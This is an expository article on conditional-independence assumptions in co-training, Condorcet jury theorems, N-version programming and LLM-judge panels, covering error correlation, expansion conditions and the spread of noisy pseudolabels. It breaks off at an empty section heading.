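# Conditional-independence assumptions in co-training, jury theorems and ensemble oversight

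## What it means for errors to be independent given the truth

Fallible sources that answer the same question are conditionally independent given the truth when someone who knows the true answer would learn nothing about one source's answer from seeing another's. Much of the theory of combining such sources depends on this assumption.

In co-training, two classifiers (programs that assign a label to each example) help train each other. In Blum and Mitchell's *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998), one classifier uses the words on a web page, the other uses the words in links to that page, and each one's predictions on new pages are added to the other's training set. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns people who vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If each voter is more often right than wrong and their errors are independent, the majority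 becomes more reliable as voters join, and its chance of being right approaches 100% (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Panels of AI judges apply the same reasoning to language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers vote on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

All these settings combine sources in the hope that when one is wrong, the others will usually be right. Two classifiers that make the same mistakes will train each other to repeat them, and nine judges who always err together are no more accurate than one.

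A supervisor is any source of labels or verdicts that trains or checks a model, whether a person, a rule or another model. A student is the model that learns from a supervisor's labels. A judge is a model that gives verdicts on outputs, and a panel is a set of judges whose verdicts are combined into a single decision, usually by majority vote. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. A pseudolabel is a label that a model or rule produces, used in place of the true label during training. In co-training, each classifier's predictions serve as pseudolabels for the other. A view is one of the two separate parts of an example that the classifiers read, such as the page or the links.

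A gold label is the label that researchers treat as true when they count errors, but it can be wrong. Kohli's gold label was the majority answer of 100 human annotators. Wherever that majority was mistaken, judges who all gave the right answer would be counted as wrong.

### Agreement that comes from the truth

Write Y for the true label of an item and J1, …, Jk for the verdicts of k judges. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, state the assumption as

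P(J1, …, Jk | Y) = P(J1 | Y) × P(J2 | Y) × … × P(Jk | Y).

Judges' errors are independent given the truth if, among items whose true label is "yes", the chance of any pattern of verdicts is the product of each judge's chance of giving its verdict, and the same holds among items whose true label is "no". Blum and Mitchell's version is stronger because it applies to the views themselves. Given a page's label, the words on the page carry no information about the words in the links to it. Any two fixed classifiers that read one view each will then also give verdicts that are independent given the label.

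Good judges should violate plain independence, which does not condition on Y. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of two competent jurors. If the first thinks the defendant is guilty, the defendant probably is guilty, so the second will probably think so too. Suppose that half of all items are truly "yes" and that two judges are each right 80% of the time, independently given the truth. They are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%, whereas under plain independence they would agree on 50%. Agreement is therefore a sign of dependent errors only when it is higher than the judges' accuracy explains.

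### Where the chance comes in

It can seem odd to speak of the probability that a fixed program makes a mistake. A deterministic program that fails once on an input will fail on it every time. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, locate the randomness in which input comes up. Each program has a set of inputs on which it fails, and its failure probability is the chance that the next input lands in that set. The same goes for a language model at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words and the one Kohli used for all nine judges. (At higher temperatures a model's answer to a single item can change from run to run, which adds a further source of chance.)

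Correlation between two such judges thus depends on which items they fail on. If each fails on 200 of 1,000 items, and the two sets are unrelated, about 200 × 200 / 1,000 = 40 items will be in both. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same baseline for programs that language models write, with test cases in place of items.

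The standard measure of the overlap starts from each judge's error record, a list with 1 for every item the judge got wrong and 0 for every item it got right. The error correlation, phi, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two such records. Here are two judges who are each wrong on 20% of items:

| | Independent errors | phi = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Only judge A wrong | 16% | 8% |
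| Only judge B wrong | 16% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |

With p1 and p2 for the two error rates and p12 for the share of items on which both are wrong,

phi = (p12 − p1·p2) / √(p1(1 − p1) · p2(1 − p2)).

In the right-hand column, the numerator is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08 and the denominator is 0.16, so phi is 0.5. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) solves the same formula for the both-wrong rate, which equals p1·p2 plus phi times the square root in the denominator.

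When the share of items both judges get wrong rises from 4% to 12%, B is wrong on 60% of A's errors instead of 20%, so B's dissent exposes only 40% of those errors instead of 80%. The judges also agree more often, on 84% of items instead of 68%, but their shared verdict is wrong 14% of the time instead of 6%. Someone without gold labels would see only the rise in agreement and might well find it reassuring.

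Phi should be interpreted alongside the error rates. Two judges cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, so if their error rates are 10% and 5%, they are both wrong on at most 5% of items. At that maximum, phi is only about 0.69, even though every error of the better judge is also an error of the other. Accuracy also affects how often both judges are wrong. If each is wrong on 10% of items and phi is still 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%, less than half the figure in the table.

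On questions with more than two possible answers, phi also doesn't show whether two judges gave the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the rate at which two models agree when both are wrong. For a whole panel, the average phi over all pairs gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes that would average out noise equally well.

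### What else to hold fixed

Items with the same label can differ in other ways, especially in difficulty. Suppose two judges each err on 5% of easy items and 35% of hard ones, with half the items of each kind, and suppose their errors are independent within each half. Each judge is wrong on 20% of all items. Both are wrong on 0.25% of the easy half and 12.25% of the hard half, or 6.25% of the total, so the phi coefficient between their errors is 0.14. The errors are correlated even though neither judge influences the other, because an error by one judge makes it more likely that the item is hard.

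Eckhardt and Lee gave the general form of this in 1985, in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, for programs that separate teams write to one specification. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program, picked at random from all those the teams might have written, fails on input x. Two programs picked independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over randomly chosen inputs, the chance that both fail is

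E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence would give, and the second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. (In the example above, the terms are 0.04 and 0.0225.) The second term can be much larger than the first. Littlewood and colleagues give a toy case in which a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs (0.58% squared), but the true figure is 0.37%, some 110 times higher.

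The same arithmetic applies when judges make more errors on items with one label than the other, for example because they lean towards "yes". Their errors are then correlated across the whole set of items, even if they are independent given the label. Gorbett and colleagues avoid mixing the two labels by counting errors only on false claims.

Independence given the label and the difficulty is therefore easier to satisfy than independence given the label alone, and Kohli tested it. He grouped 1,000 items by how much the human annotators disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's error record within each group. Shuffling preserves each judge's error rate and the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between judges. The average phi was 0.391 in the real data and 0.060 after shuffling.

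So difficulty for humans explains little of the correlation. Difficulty for language models might explain more, since items that people find easy may be hard for models generally, and a few broad groups measure difficulty only coarsely. But saying that an item is hard for language models in general is nearly the same as saying that the models share a failing.

A common cause is a factor that moves several sources' answers together. Dietrich and Spiekermann's example is the weather. If sunshine makes jurors lenient, then even among innocent defendants, one juror's vote of "innocent" makes it more likely that the sun is out, and so that the next juror will be lenient too. Witness reports that every juror hears, and concepts and methods they all learned, are also common causes. For AI judges, Balasubramanian and colleagues name shared pretraining text, architectures and prompts. One of the models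 they discuss adds a hidden factor Z, and the judges' answers are independent only given both Z and the truth Y.

The reasoning goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* presents his principle as the claim that if two events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause C. Under the principle, holding C fixed removes the correlation, so P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) · P(B | C), and the same equation holds for the cases where C is absent.

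Independence given the truth and all the common causes is the easiest version to believe but the least useful, because most voters will be wrong in some of the circumstances it holds fixed, and taking a majority vote among more voters does not help there. In the extreme case of conditioning on the exact item, the assumption adds nothing, because a deterministic judge's verdict is then a constant and constants are trivially independent.

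Holding the truth fixed can also create dependence. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine two agents who each watch a different suspect, where the suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. The agents' opinions can be entirely independent before the truth is fixed. But if there is no meeting and the first agent expects one, he must have seen his suspect leave. The other suspect therefore stayed home, so the second agent expects no meeting. Two reviewers who each check one half of a proof would be in the same position.

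### Judges who never communicate

In a secret ballot, no vote influences another, so the votes are causally independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to conclude that they are also statistically independent. Blum and Mitchell defended their assumption on similar causal grounds, arguing that the person who writes a page usually doesn't write the links to it, but they called the assumption only a somewhat plausible starting point.

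In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the finished versions vote on each output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write an anti-missile program from the same specification, under instructions not to discuss it with one another. On a million random inputs, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with the roughly 126 that the individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent. Some of the overlap came from different students making the same mistake. One program failed on 231 inputs because its author had forgotten one of the ways three points can lie on a line. A second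 program failed on 37 inputs for the same reason, and the first failed on all 37 of those too.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Their 48 programs came from five agent systems, in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, against an expected 115. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues list the common specification and shared training text among the possible confounders, but their design cannot separate these. Neither experiment separates shared misconceptions from difficulty, because the expected counts of 126 and 115 treat every input as equally hard. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in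 their baseline, and analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately to reduce it.

Voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible trios of the agents' programs, the majority vote failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The worst trio still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of its three programs failed on each of them.

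## Co-training with independent views

A crawler can gather millions of unlabelled web pages, but people have to label pages by hand before a classifier can learn from them through ordinary supervised learning. Blum and Mitchell asked whether unlabelled pages could replace most of the labelled ones. An unlabelled page does not by itself indicate whether it is, say, the home page of a university course, but its two views, the words on the page (x1) and the words in links to it (x2), should lead to the same label.

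### What unlabelled pages can rule out

The model assumes that each view alone determines the label. One function, f1, gives the right label from the page's words, and another, f2, gives it from the link words, so f1(x1) = f2(x2) for every page that can occur. Blum and Mitchell call a pair of functions compatible with the data if the two never disagree. A learner can therefore discard any pair that disagrees on even one unlabelled page.

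They draw this as a bipartite graph. Each possible page text is a point on the left, each possible link text is a point on the right, and each web page is a line from its text to its link text. Two lines that meet at a point must have the same label, because f1 or f2 gives that point only one label. All the lines in a connected piece of the graph therefore share a label, so one labelled page determines the label of every page in that piece.

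A learner that only memorises needs on the order of N labelled pages if it has one view and there are N equally common page texts. If it has two views, and enough unlabelled pages to reveal a graph of k connected pieces, it needs on the order of k/ε labelled pages to reduce the share it cannot label to ε. Unlabelled pages are useless if each page text always comes with its own link text, because each pair then forms a separate piece. If any course-page text is equally likely to occur with any course-page link text, and the same holds for the other pages, about N log N unlabelled pages are enough to leave only two pieces, one for each label.

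Yarowsky's 1995 method for telling whether "plant" means a factory or a living thing can be drawn as the same two-sided graph, with documents as the points on the left and the words around each use of "plant" as the points on the right. The word nearly always keeps one meaning within a document, so a clear use can show what the unclear ones in that document mean.

### A weak rule as a source of random noise

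Whole page texts seldom repeat, so a practical learner has to generalise from texts it has seen to texts it has not. For this, Blum and Mitchell add the assumption that the views are independent given the label. For any page text a and link text b that can occur together,

Pr[x1 = a | x2 = b] = Pr[x1 = a | f2(x2) = f2(b)],

and the same holds with the views exchanged.

They also assume that the learner starts with a "weakly useful" rule h that uses only the page. The rule must label a non-negligible share of pages positive, and those pages must be noticeably more likely to be truly positive than a page picked at random. Their example is a rule that labels a page a course home page if it contains the word "handouts".

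A learner tolerates random classification noise if it still finds an accurate rule when each training label is flipped with a fixed probability below one half, regardless of the example's content. By Theorem 1, if such a learner exists for the link view, and the views are independent given the label, then a weakly useful rule and unlabelled pages are enough to learn the target to any desired accuracy.

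For the proof, let p be the share of all pages that are course home pages, c the share that contain "handouts", and q the share of pages with "handouts" that are course home pages. The rule makes two kinds of mistake. It misses a fraction α of course pages and wrongly accepts a fraction β of other pages:

α = 1 − qc/p

β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p)

These follow from Bayes' theorem and hold whether or not the views are independent. The learner then attaches the rule's prediction for each page to the page's link text as a pseudolabel. This step uses conditional independence, which means that among course pages, the link text is unrelated to whether the page contains "handouts". Every course page's link text therefore has the same chance α of getting the wrong pseudolabel. Likewise, every other page's link text has the same chance β. The pseudolabels are thus equivalent to true labels flipped at random,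 at rate α for positives and β for negatives.

The two rates add up to

α + β = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p)),

which is below 1 whenever q is greater than p. The last step, a lemma, is that a learner that copes with equal noise rates below one half can also cope with unequal rates, provided their sum is below 1.

Suppose that half of all pages are course home pages (p = 0.5), 20% of pages contain "handouts" (c = 0.2), and 70% of those are course home pages (q = 0.7). A rule that labels pages containing "handouts" as positive then misses 72% of course pages (α = 0.72) and mislabels 12% of other pages (β = 0.12), so α + β = 0.84. The learner can equalize these error rates by changing a random 37.5% of the negative pseudolabels to positive. Course pages then have the wrong pseudolabel with probability 0.72 × 0.625 = 0.45, and other pages with probability 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.375 = 0.45. This is ordinary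 noise at a rate of 45%, which is high but below one half.

In practice the learner doesn't know α and β. It can try many amounts of flipping and compare the resulting classifiers, but Blum and Mitchell warn in an extended version of the paper that it should not just pick the one that agrees best with the pseudolabels. In the example, the perfectly correct classifier disagrees with them on 42% of pages, while one that always answers "no" disagrees on only 20%. Blum and Mitchell instead compute the disagreement rate separately for positive and negative pseudolabels and average the two rates. The correct classifier then scores 37.5%, against 50% for the constant "no". In his lecture slides *Semi-Supervised Learning*, Blum (2018) recommends a simpler version, balancing the data so that half the observed labels are positive.

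### Why so weak a rule is enough

The "handouts" rule in the example is right on 58% of pages, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A classifier trained on the rule's labels can still get arbitrarily close to 100% accuracy.

A weak rule's mistakes average out over many pages. "Handouts" appears on 28% of course pages and 12% of others, and under conditional independence these percentages are the same whatever the link text. Suppose the links to 1,000 pages share a phrase. If all the pages are course pages, about 280 will contain the word, and if none are, about 120 will. The learner can easily tell these cases apart, even though the word doesn't reliably classify any single page. A weaker rule has a smaller gap between the two percentages. If the gap halves, the learner needs about four times as many pages to detect it, but unlabelled pages are easy to collect.

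The condition α + β < 1 requires the rule to label a higher fraction of positives than of negatives as positive. In Blum's example, the word "syllabus" appears on a third of course pages and a sixth of other pages, which would be enough.

This method requires the mistakes in the pseudolabels to be unrelated to the links. Suppose that lecturers who post handouts tend to attract links that say "lecture notes". Course pages with such links would then get positive pseudolabels more often than other course pages. The classifier would partly learn to predict the word "handouts" instead of the label, and training on more unlabelled pages would only strengthen this tendency.

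The assumption that each view determines the label matters much less. In the extended version, Blum and Mitchell allow pages on which f1 and f2 disagree, but still assume the views are independent given the values of these functions. Let p11 be the share of pages that both functions label positive, p00 the share that both label negative, and p10 and p01 the shares on which they disagree in each direction. The noise in the weak rule's labels is still low enough to learn from in the other view if p11·p00 exceeds p10·p01 by some margin. If the functions in the example disagree on 20% of pages, equally often in each direction, the sum of the noise rates rises only from 0.84 to about 0.90.

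### The same reduction in the study of label noise

Researchers who study noisy labels have since treated the theorem as a result in their own field. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites Blum and Mitchell's paper for class-conditional noise, where the chance of a wrong label depends only on the example's true class. Conditional independence makes a weak rule's mistakes this kind of noise.

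Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues give the fullest treatment in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2016). They measure noise by the share of positive labels that are wrong and the share of negative labels that are wrong. In the "handouts" example, these shares are 30% and 45% of the pseudolabels of each kind. The two shares must also add up to less than 1, a condition they credit to Blum and Mitchell's paper. They also explain the reweighting. Of the measures built from the error rates on the two classes, only the average of those rates guarantees that the best classifier on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones.

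Blanchard and colleagues' theorem on co-training does not assume that a view determines the label. It allows link texts to be ambiguous, so that even the best possible classifier sometimes errs. As the number of unlabelled pages grows, the learner's error rate approaches that of this best classifier. The theorem still requires the views to be independent given the label, and it also requires the two classes to be "mutually irreducible", which roughly means that some link texts make a course page almost certain and others almost rule it out. Without such clear cases, the learner couldn't tell whether a mixture of labels came from noise or from real ambiguity.

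Under this independence condition, the learner can estimate the noise without any true labels. In a test on handwritten 3s and 8s, Blanchard and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong in one class and 25% in the other, and their method estimated 13% and 26%. These estimates are close, but the researchers had added the noise at random, so it met the independence requirement by construction.

Research on training strong AI models with labels from weaker ones uses the same reduction. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) recovers Blum and Mitchell's bounds as a special case.

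### A result too good to believe

Blum and Mitchell wrote that the theorem could be taken as showing why conditional independence is "not really so plausible after all". They explain in a footnote that if the views are independent given the label, any text that can occur on a course page can occur with any link text for a course page. The graph then has two connected pieces, and only four ways of labelling it are compatible: the true labelling, its reverse, all positive and all negative. Unlabelled data alone would narrow a huge set of possible classifiers to these four, and the weak rule would be needed only to choose among them.

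If web pages were like this, classifying them would need almost no human labels. Blum describes how a single labelled example can be enough for classifiers that draw a straight boundary between the classes. The learner repeatedly picks a random boundary and uses it as the weak rule. Each result is close to one of the four labellings, and the learner uses the labelled example to pick out the true one.

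Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2011) measured how much of this saving comes from the independence assumption. Without special assumptions, a learner needs about d/ε labelled examples, where ε is the target error rate and d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the richness of the set of classifiers it chooses from. If the views are independent given the label, it needs only about √(d1·d2/ε), where d1 and d2 are the dimensions for the two views, even without unlabelled data. For dimensions of 100 and a target error of 1%, the number of labelled examples falls from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and enough unlabelled data reduces it to one.

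Real pages break the assumption because the two views share a topic as well as a label. A link that reads "Operating Systems" is more likely to lead to a page that mentions operating systems than to one about medieval poetry, even if both are course home pages. Different people may have written the page and the link, but the views are still related because both describe the same course.

### The algorithm and its first test

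The algorithm that Blum and Mitchell tested differs from the procedure in the proof. It doesn't take one weak rule and label everything with it. Two classifiers start from a few labelled pages and take turns adding the pages they are surest of:

1. Draw a pool of 75 pages at random from the unlabelled ones.
2. Train one classifier on the words of the labelled pages and another on the words in links to them.
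3. Let each classifier choose from the pool the one page it most confidently calls positive and the three it most confidently calls negative.
4. Add these pages, with their pseudolabels, to the training set that both classifiers share.
5. Refill the pool with eight random pages and return to step 2, for 30 rounds in all.

Both classifiers were naive Bayes classifiers, which weigh each word separately, as though words occurred independently of one another given the label.

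Under conditional independence, a classifier can choose only the cases it is confident about without biasing the other classifier's sample within each class. The page classifier chooses by page words alone, so among the course pages it picks, the link texts are a random sample of link texts for course pages. In practice, the assumption can fail, for example if the page classifier is surest about pages on operating systems. The link classifier will then see mostly links about operating systems.

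The data were 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four American universities, of which 22% were course home pages. For each of five random splits, Blum and Mitchell set aside 263 pages for testing, gave the algorithm 3 positive and 9 negative labelled pages, and used the other 776 as unlabelled data. The table gives the average percentage of test pages that each classifier misclassified. The combined classifier multiplies the probabilities from the other two, which again treats the views as independent given the label.

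| | Page words | Link words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 12 labelled pages | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| After co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Always answering "no" would give an error rate of 22%. Co-training reduced the combined classifier's errors from about 29 test pages to about 13, a drop too large for the choice of test pages alone to explain. The link classifier made about two fewer errors, which could easily be due to chance. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links may contain too few words to support a good classifier.

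This is evidence that co-training can work, on one set of pages and for one category. The five splits all came from the same 1,051 pages, and the paper gives only averages, so a reader cannot tell how much the result depended on which 12 pages had labels. According to the extended version, performance was also sensitive to the choice of three negatives for every positive. That ratio roughly matches the true proportions, which somebody with 12 labels might not know.

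The experiment also doesn't show that independence caused the gain. That would have required comparing co-training with a single classifier that labels pages for itself, or with views made by dividing the words at random. The authors called for further experiments to find out what produced the pattern. *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (2000) supplied some of these comparisons and found that algorithms that use a natural, independent split of the features do better than algorithms that ignore it.

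Du, Ling and Zhou (2010), in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, later checked the assumptions on the same collection of course pages, using all of its labels. Classifiers trained on either view, or on both, were right about 88% of the time or more. To test independence, the researchers tried to predict each feature of one view from the whole of the other, separately within each class. These predictions were at most about 15 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the feature's most common value. The researchers consider both results good enough to explain why co-training does well on these pages. But the independence test understates dependence for rare words. If a word appears on 2% of pages, guessing that it is absent is right 98% of the time, so even perfect prediction would gain only two points.

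Du and colleagues also tried co-training on 30 standard datasets that have no natural views, dividing the features at random. Co-training significantly improved accuracy on 5, reduced it on 8 and made no clear difference on 17. Checking the assumptions in advance would help to avoid cases where co-training reduces accuracy, but they found such checks unreliable when the labelled set is small, which is when people turn to co-training.

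## Co-training when the views are dependent

If the two views of every page are identical (x1 = x2), two classifiers trained with the same method on the same 12 labelled pages will also be identical. They will agree on every unlabelled page, including the ones they get wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that a label is correct. Each will give the other only pseudolabels that the other would have assigned anyway.

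Real views usually lie somewhere between identical and independent. Theorists have found several conditions weaker than independence under which co-training still works, but each rules out some kinds of data or learner.

### Disagreement as a limit on error

In *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001), Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester proved that if the views are independent given the label, the rate at which two classifiers disagree on unlabelled data limits how often they are wrong. This gives users a bound on accuracy that they can compute from unlabelled data, which Blum and Mitchell's theorem does not. The intuition, from information theory, is that under independence one classifier's output can carry information about the other's only through the label, so two classifiers that agree often must both be closely related to the label.

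Take two classifiers, h1 and h2, that answer "yes" or "no". Among the items that h2 labels "yes", let d be the share that h1 labels "no", and let a be the share that truly are "yes". Some of the disagreements are true positives that h1 misses, so

d ≥ a · P(h1 = no | Y = yes, h2 = yes).

If the views are independent given the label, h2's answer makes no difference to the last probability, which is then simply h1's miss rate, P(h1 = no | Y = yes). The miss rate is therefore at most d/a. Nobody can observe a without labels, but Dasgupta and colleagues show that it is at least 1 − 2d, provided that the classifiers agree more often than they disagree on each of the two answers. With plenty of unlabelled data, this gives

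P(h1 = no | Y = yes) ≤ d / (1 − 2d).

For smaller samples, the theorem adds a correction that grows with the complexity of the classifiers. The condition on each answer excludes pairs that agree for trivial reasons, such as two classifiers that always output "yes". The user still needs a few labelled examples to tell a good pair from the same pair with its answers reversed.

The theorem also covers classifiers that abstain on some items, and bounds their errors only on the items they do label. This supports the practice of labelling the surest cases first. It also supports Collins and Singer's 1999 proposal, made without a proof, to choose the two classifiers to maximise their agreement.

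The proof breaks down if h1 and h2 miss the same items. Among the items that h2 labels "yes", h1 may then miss no positives at all, however many it misses elsewhere. For example, if half of all items are truly "yes" and each classifier is wrong on 5% of the items of each kind, the bound depends on the error correlation within each kind as follows:

| Error correlation (phi) | Disagreement | Bound on the miss rate | True miss rate |
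|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 11.7% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 4.75% | 5.2% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Under independence the bound is more than twice the true error rate, which is why it still holds at a phi of 0.5. More generally, if classifiers h1 and h2 have error rates p1 and p2 and are both wrong on a share p12 of items, they disagree on a share p1 + p2 − 2·p12. This is at least p1 as long as h1 repeats no more than half of h2's errors (p12 ≤ p2/2). If h1 repeats more than half, the disagreement rate understates h1's error rate. The user can't tell from unlabelled data whether a pair meets this condition.

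### Weak dependence

Dasgupta and colleagues called independence at best approximately true in practice, and suggested looking for bounds that hold even if the views share a little information beyond the label. Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, relaxed the assumption to weak dependence and showed that co-training and Yarowsky's method for telling apart the meanings of a word rest on different independence assumptions.

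Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, restate weak dependence as follows. Let S1 be any set of page texts that can occur on course home pages, and S2 any set of link texts that can occur with them. Then, among course pages, for some α greater than 0,

Pr(S2 | S1) ≥ α · Pr(S2).

If the views were independent, the two probabilities would be equal. Under weak dependence, a kind of link can be rarer than usual among the pages in S1, but its frequency there must be at least a fixed fraction of its usual frequency.

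That is enough for a classifier to learn from a single round of pseudolabels. Suppose α is 0.2, the page classifier confidently labels a small set of course pages, and a link classifier trained on those pages misses 1% of them. The link texts it misses can be at most five times as common among all course pages as among the labeled ones, so it misses at most 5% overall. A small and unrepresentative starting set can therefore lead to a good classifier for the whole class.

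But the condition fails whenever two sets of texts never occur together, as happens in nearly every real collection. If no page about operating systems has a link that mentions medieval poetry, for example, the left side of the inequality is zero and no positive α satisfies it.

Wang and Zhou (2010), in *A New Analysis of Co-Training*, describe weak dependence differently, as an upper limit. Groups of texts from the two views may occur together at most τ times as often as they would by chance. This allows some pairs of topics never to occur together, but it excludes very little unless τ is small. If there are n equally common topics and the views are identical, each topic occurs with its copy in the other view n times as often as chance predicts, so τ = n satisfies the inequality even though co-training can achieve nothing.

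### Labels that spread over several rounds

Balcan and colleagues replaced these conditions in 2004 with one that suits the step-by-step algorithm people actually use. They call a classifier confident about an example if it labels it positive, and otherwise treat it as having no opinion. Let S1 be the page texts about which the page classifier is confident, and S2 the link texts about which the link classifier is. The data are ε-expanding if, for every possible S1 and S2, and counting only true positives,

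Pr(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε · min[Pr(both are confident), Pr(neither is)].

Co-training makes progress only on examples about which exactly one classifier is confident, because the other classifier can learn from its labels. Expansion guarantees a supply of such examples until almost all examples are labeled.

A small graph shows how this works. Suppose course pages fall into six page topics, A1 to A6, and their links into six link topics, B1 to B6. Each classifier treats all texts on the same topic alike. The first label is on a page in A1, and each step passes labels from one view to the other.

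| Link topics that occur with each page topic | Result |
|---|---|
| All six | Labels reach all 12 topics in 2 steps |
| Two, arranged in one ring | Labels reach all 12 topics in 6 steps |
| Two, arranged in two separate rings | Labels stop after 6 topics |
| One | Labels stop after 2 topics |

The first row shows independent views and the last shows identical views. In the single ring, A1 occurs with B1 and B2, A2 with B2 and B3, and so on up to A6, which occurs with B6 and B1. The first step labels B1 and B2. Because B1 also occurs with A6, and B2 with A2, the second step labels A6 and A2. Later steps label B6 and B3, then A5 and A3, then B5 and B4, and finally A4.

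If the 12 combinations of page and link topic are equally common, the ring is expanding with ε = 0.4. The hardest case is when the classifiers are confident about six neighbouring topics, such as A1 to A3 and B2 to B4. Both classifiers are then confident about five combinations and neither is confident about another five. Only one classifier is confident about each of the remaining two, so only those two can pass a label on.

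In the third row, topics A1 to A3 occur only with B1 to B3, and A4 to A6 only with B4 to B6. Each page topic still has two partners, as in the single ring. But once the labels have covered A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, the classifiers agree perfectly about which pages they recognise, so there is no example about which only one is confident. Half of the course pages remain unlabelled, and the data are not expanding for any positive ε.

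Independence would make even a tiny confident set in one view expand to nearly the whole of the other view, and so would weak dependence, which is why a single round is enough in both cases. Under expansion alone, the confident set may grow by only a modest factor each time. Balcan and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed is at most of the order of

(1/ε) · log(1/target error) + (1/ε) · (1/ρ),

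where ρ is the share of examples about which at least one classifier is confident at the start. A single ring with 60 topics on each side would take 60 steps. Growth is much faster if each page topic occurs with three link topics chosen at random, because such graphs are almost always expanding and the number of labelled topics then multiplies from step to step.

Even nearly identical views can satisfy the expansion condition. In another example from the paper, each view is a list of d numbers, and the positives fill a box in d-dimensional space. The second view copies the first, except that one number, picked at random, is redrawn. With d = 100, the views normally share 99 of their 100 numbers. Weak dependence fails because two regions that differ on every number never occur together. The data are still expanding, with ε proportional to 1/d, because the redrawn number lets a confident set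 grow a little in each round.

Expansion is a stronger condition than co-training needs, because it must hold for every possible pair of confident sets, including pairs that would never arise. Wang and Zhou (2010) represent each view as a graph that connects similar examples, and assume that connected examples always have the same label. They show that co-training then labels every example correctly if and only if each unlabelled example has a path to a labelled one, where the path may use connections from either view. In the example of the two separate rings, one labelled page in the second ring would be enough.

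One can check whether such paths exist without further labels, but not whether connected examples share a label. Without assuming that connected examples share a label, Wang and Zhou also require that correctly labelled neighbours have more influence than wrongly labelled ones each time labels spread to a new group of examples.

### Confident mistakes

Balcan and colleagues drop the independence assumption but require learners that are never "confident but wrong". Formally, each learner must be able to learn from positive examples alone, and the set it labels positive must contain no negatives. Few kinds of classifier guarantee this. A learner can do so if the positives fill a box, by drawing the smallest box around the positive examples it has seen. That box may miss some positives, but it can't include a negative.

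Blum and Mitchell did not need such a strict condition, because under conditional independence a weak rule's mistakes average out. Under expansion, the mistakes may be concentrated in one part of the data, where the next learner will treat them as a pattern. The mistakes can then spread just as correct labels do.

Balcan and colleagues model this by supposing that the views call for different labels on a fraction η of examples. Let cov be the share of positives that the classifiers label positive, and opp the share of negatives that they wrongly label positive. In each round,

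cov grows by ε · cov · (1 − cov) + η · (growth of opp),

opp grows by ε · opp · (1 − opp) + η · (growth of cov).

With ε = 1, η = 1% and 1% of the positives labelled at the start, these equations give coverage of 92% after eight rounds, with 7% of negatives mislabelled. If the two classes are equally common, overall accuracy is then about 93%. A ninth round barely changes it. After 14 rounds, the classifiers label nearly everything positive and accuracy is back to about 50%.

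The turning point comes when cov and opp add to 1. Correct and wrong labels each spread fastest when they have reached half of their class, so wrong labels are just starting to spread quickly when correct ones have almost no positives left to reach. The researchers saw this pattern when they simulated graphs with 5,000 clusters of examples per class in each view and noise rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The model is only a heuristic, and it assumes that correct and wrong labels spread equally easily. Still, it gives a reason to stop co-training early and to hold out some labelled examples to judge when, since the two classifiers may keep agreeing while accuracy falls.

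Pierce and Cardie (2001), in *Limitations of co-training for natural language learning from large datasets*, found a limit of this kind with real text. They trained classifiers to mark base noun phrases, the simplest noun phrases in a sentence, a task that usually requires a large amount of labelled text. Co-training removed 36% of the difference in error between their classifiers and ones trained on fully labelled data, but further improvement stalled as the quality of the pseudolabels declined.

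### Different learners instead of different views

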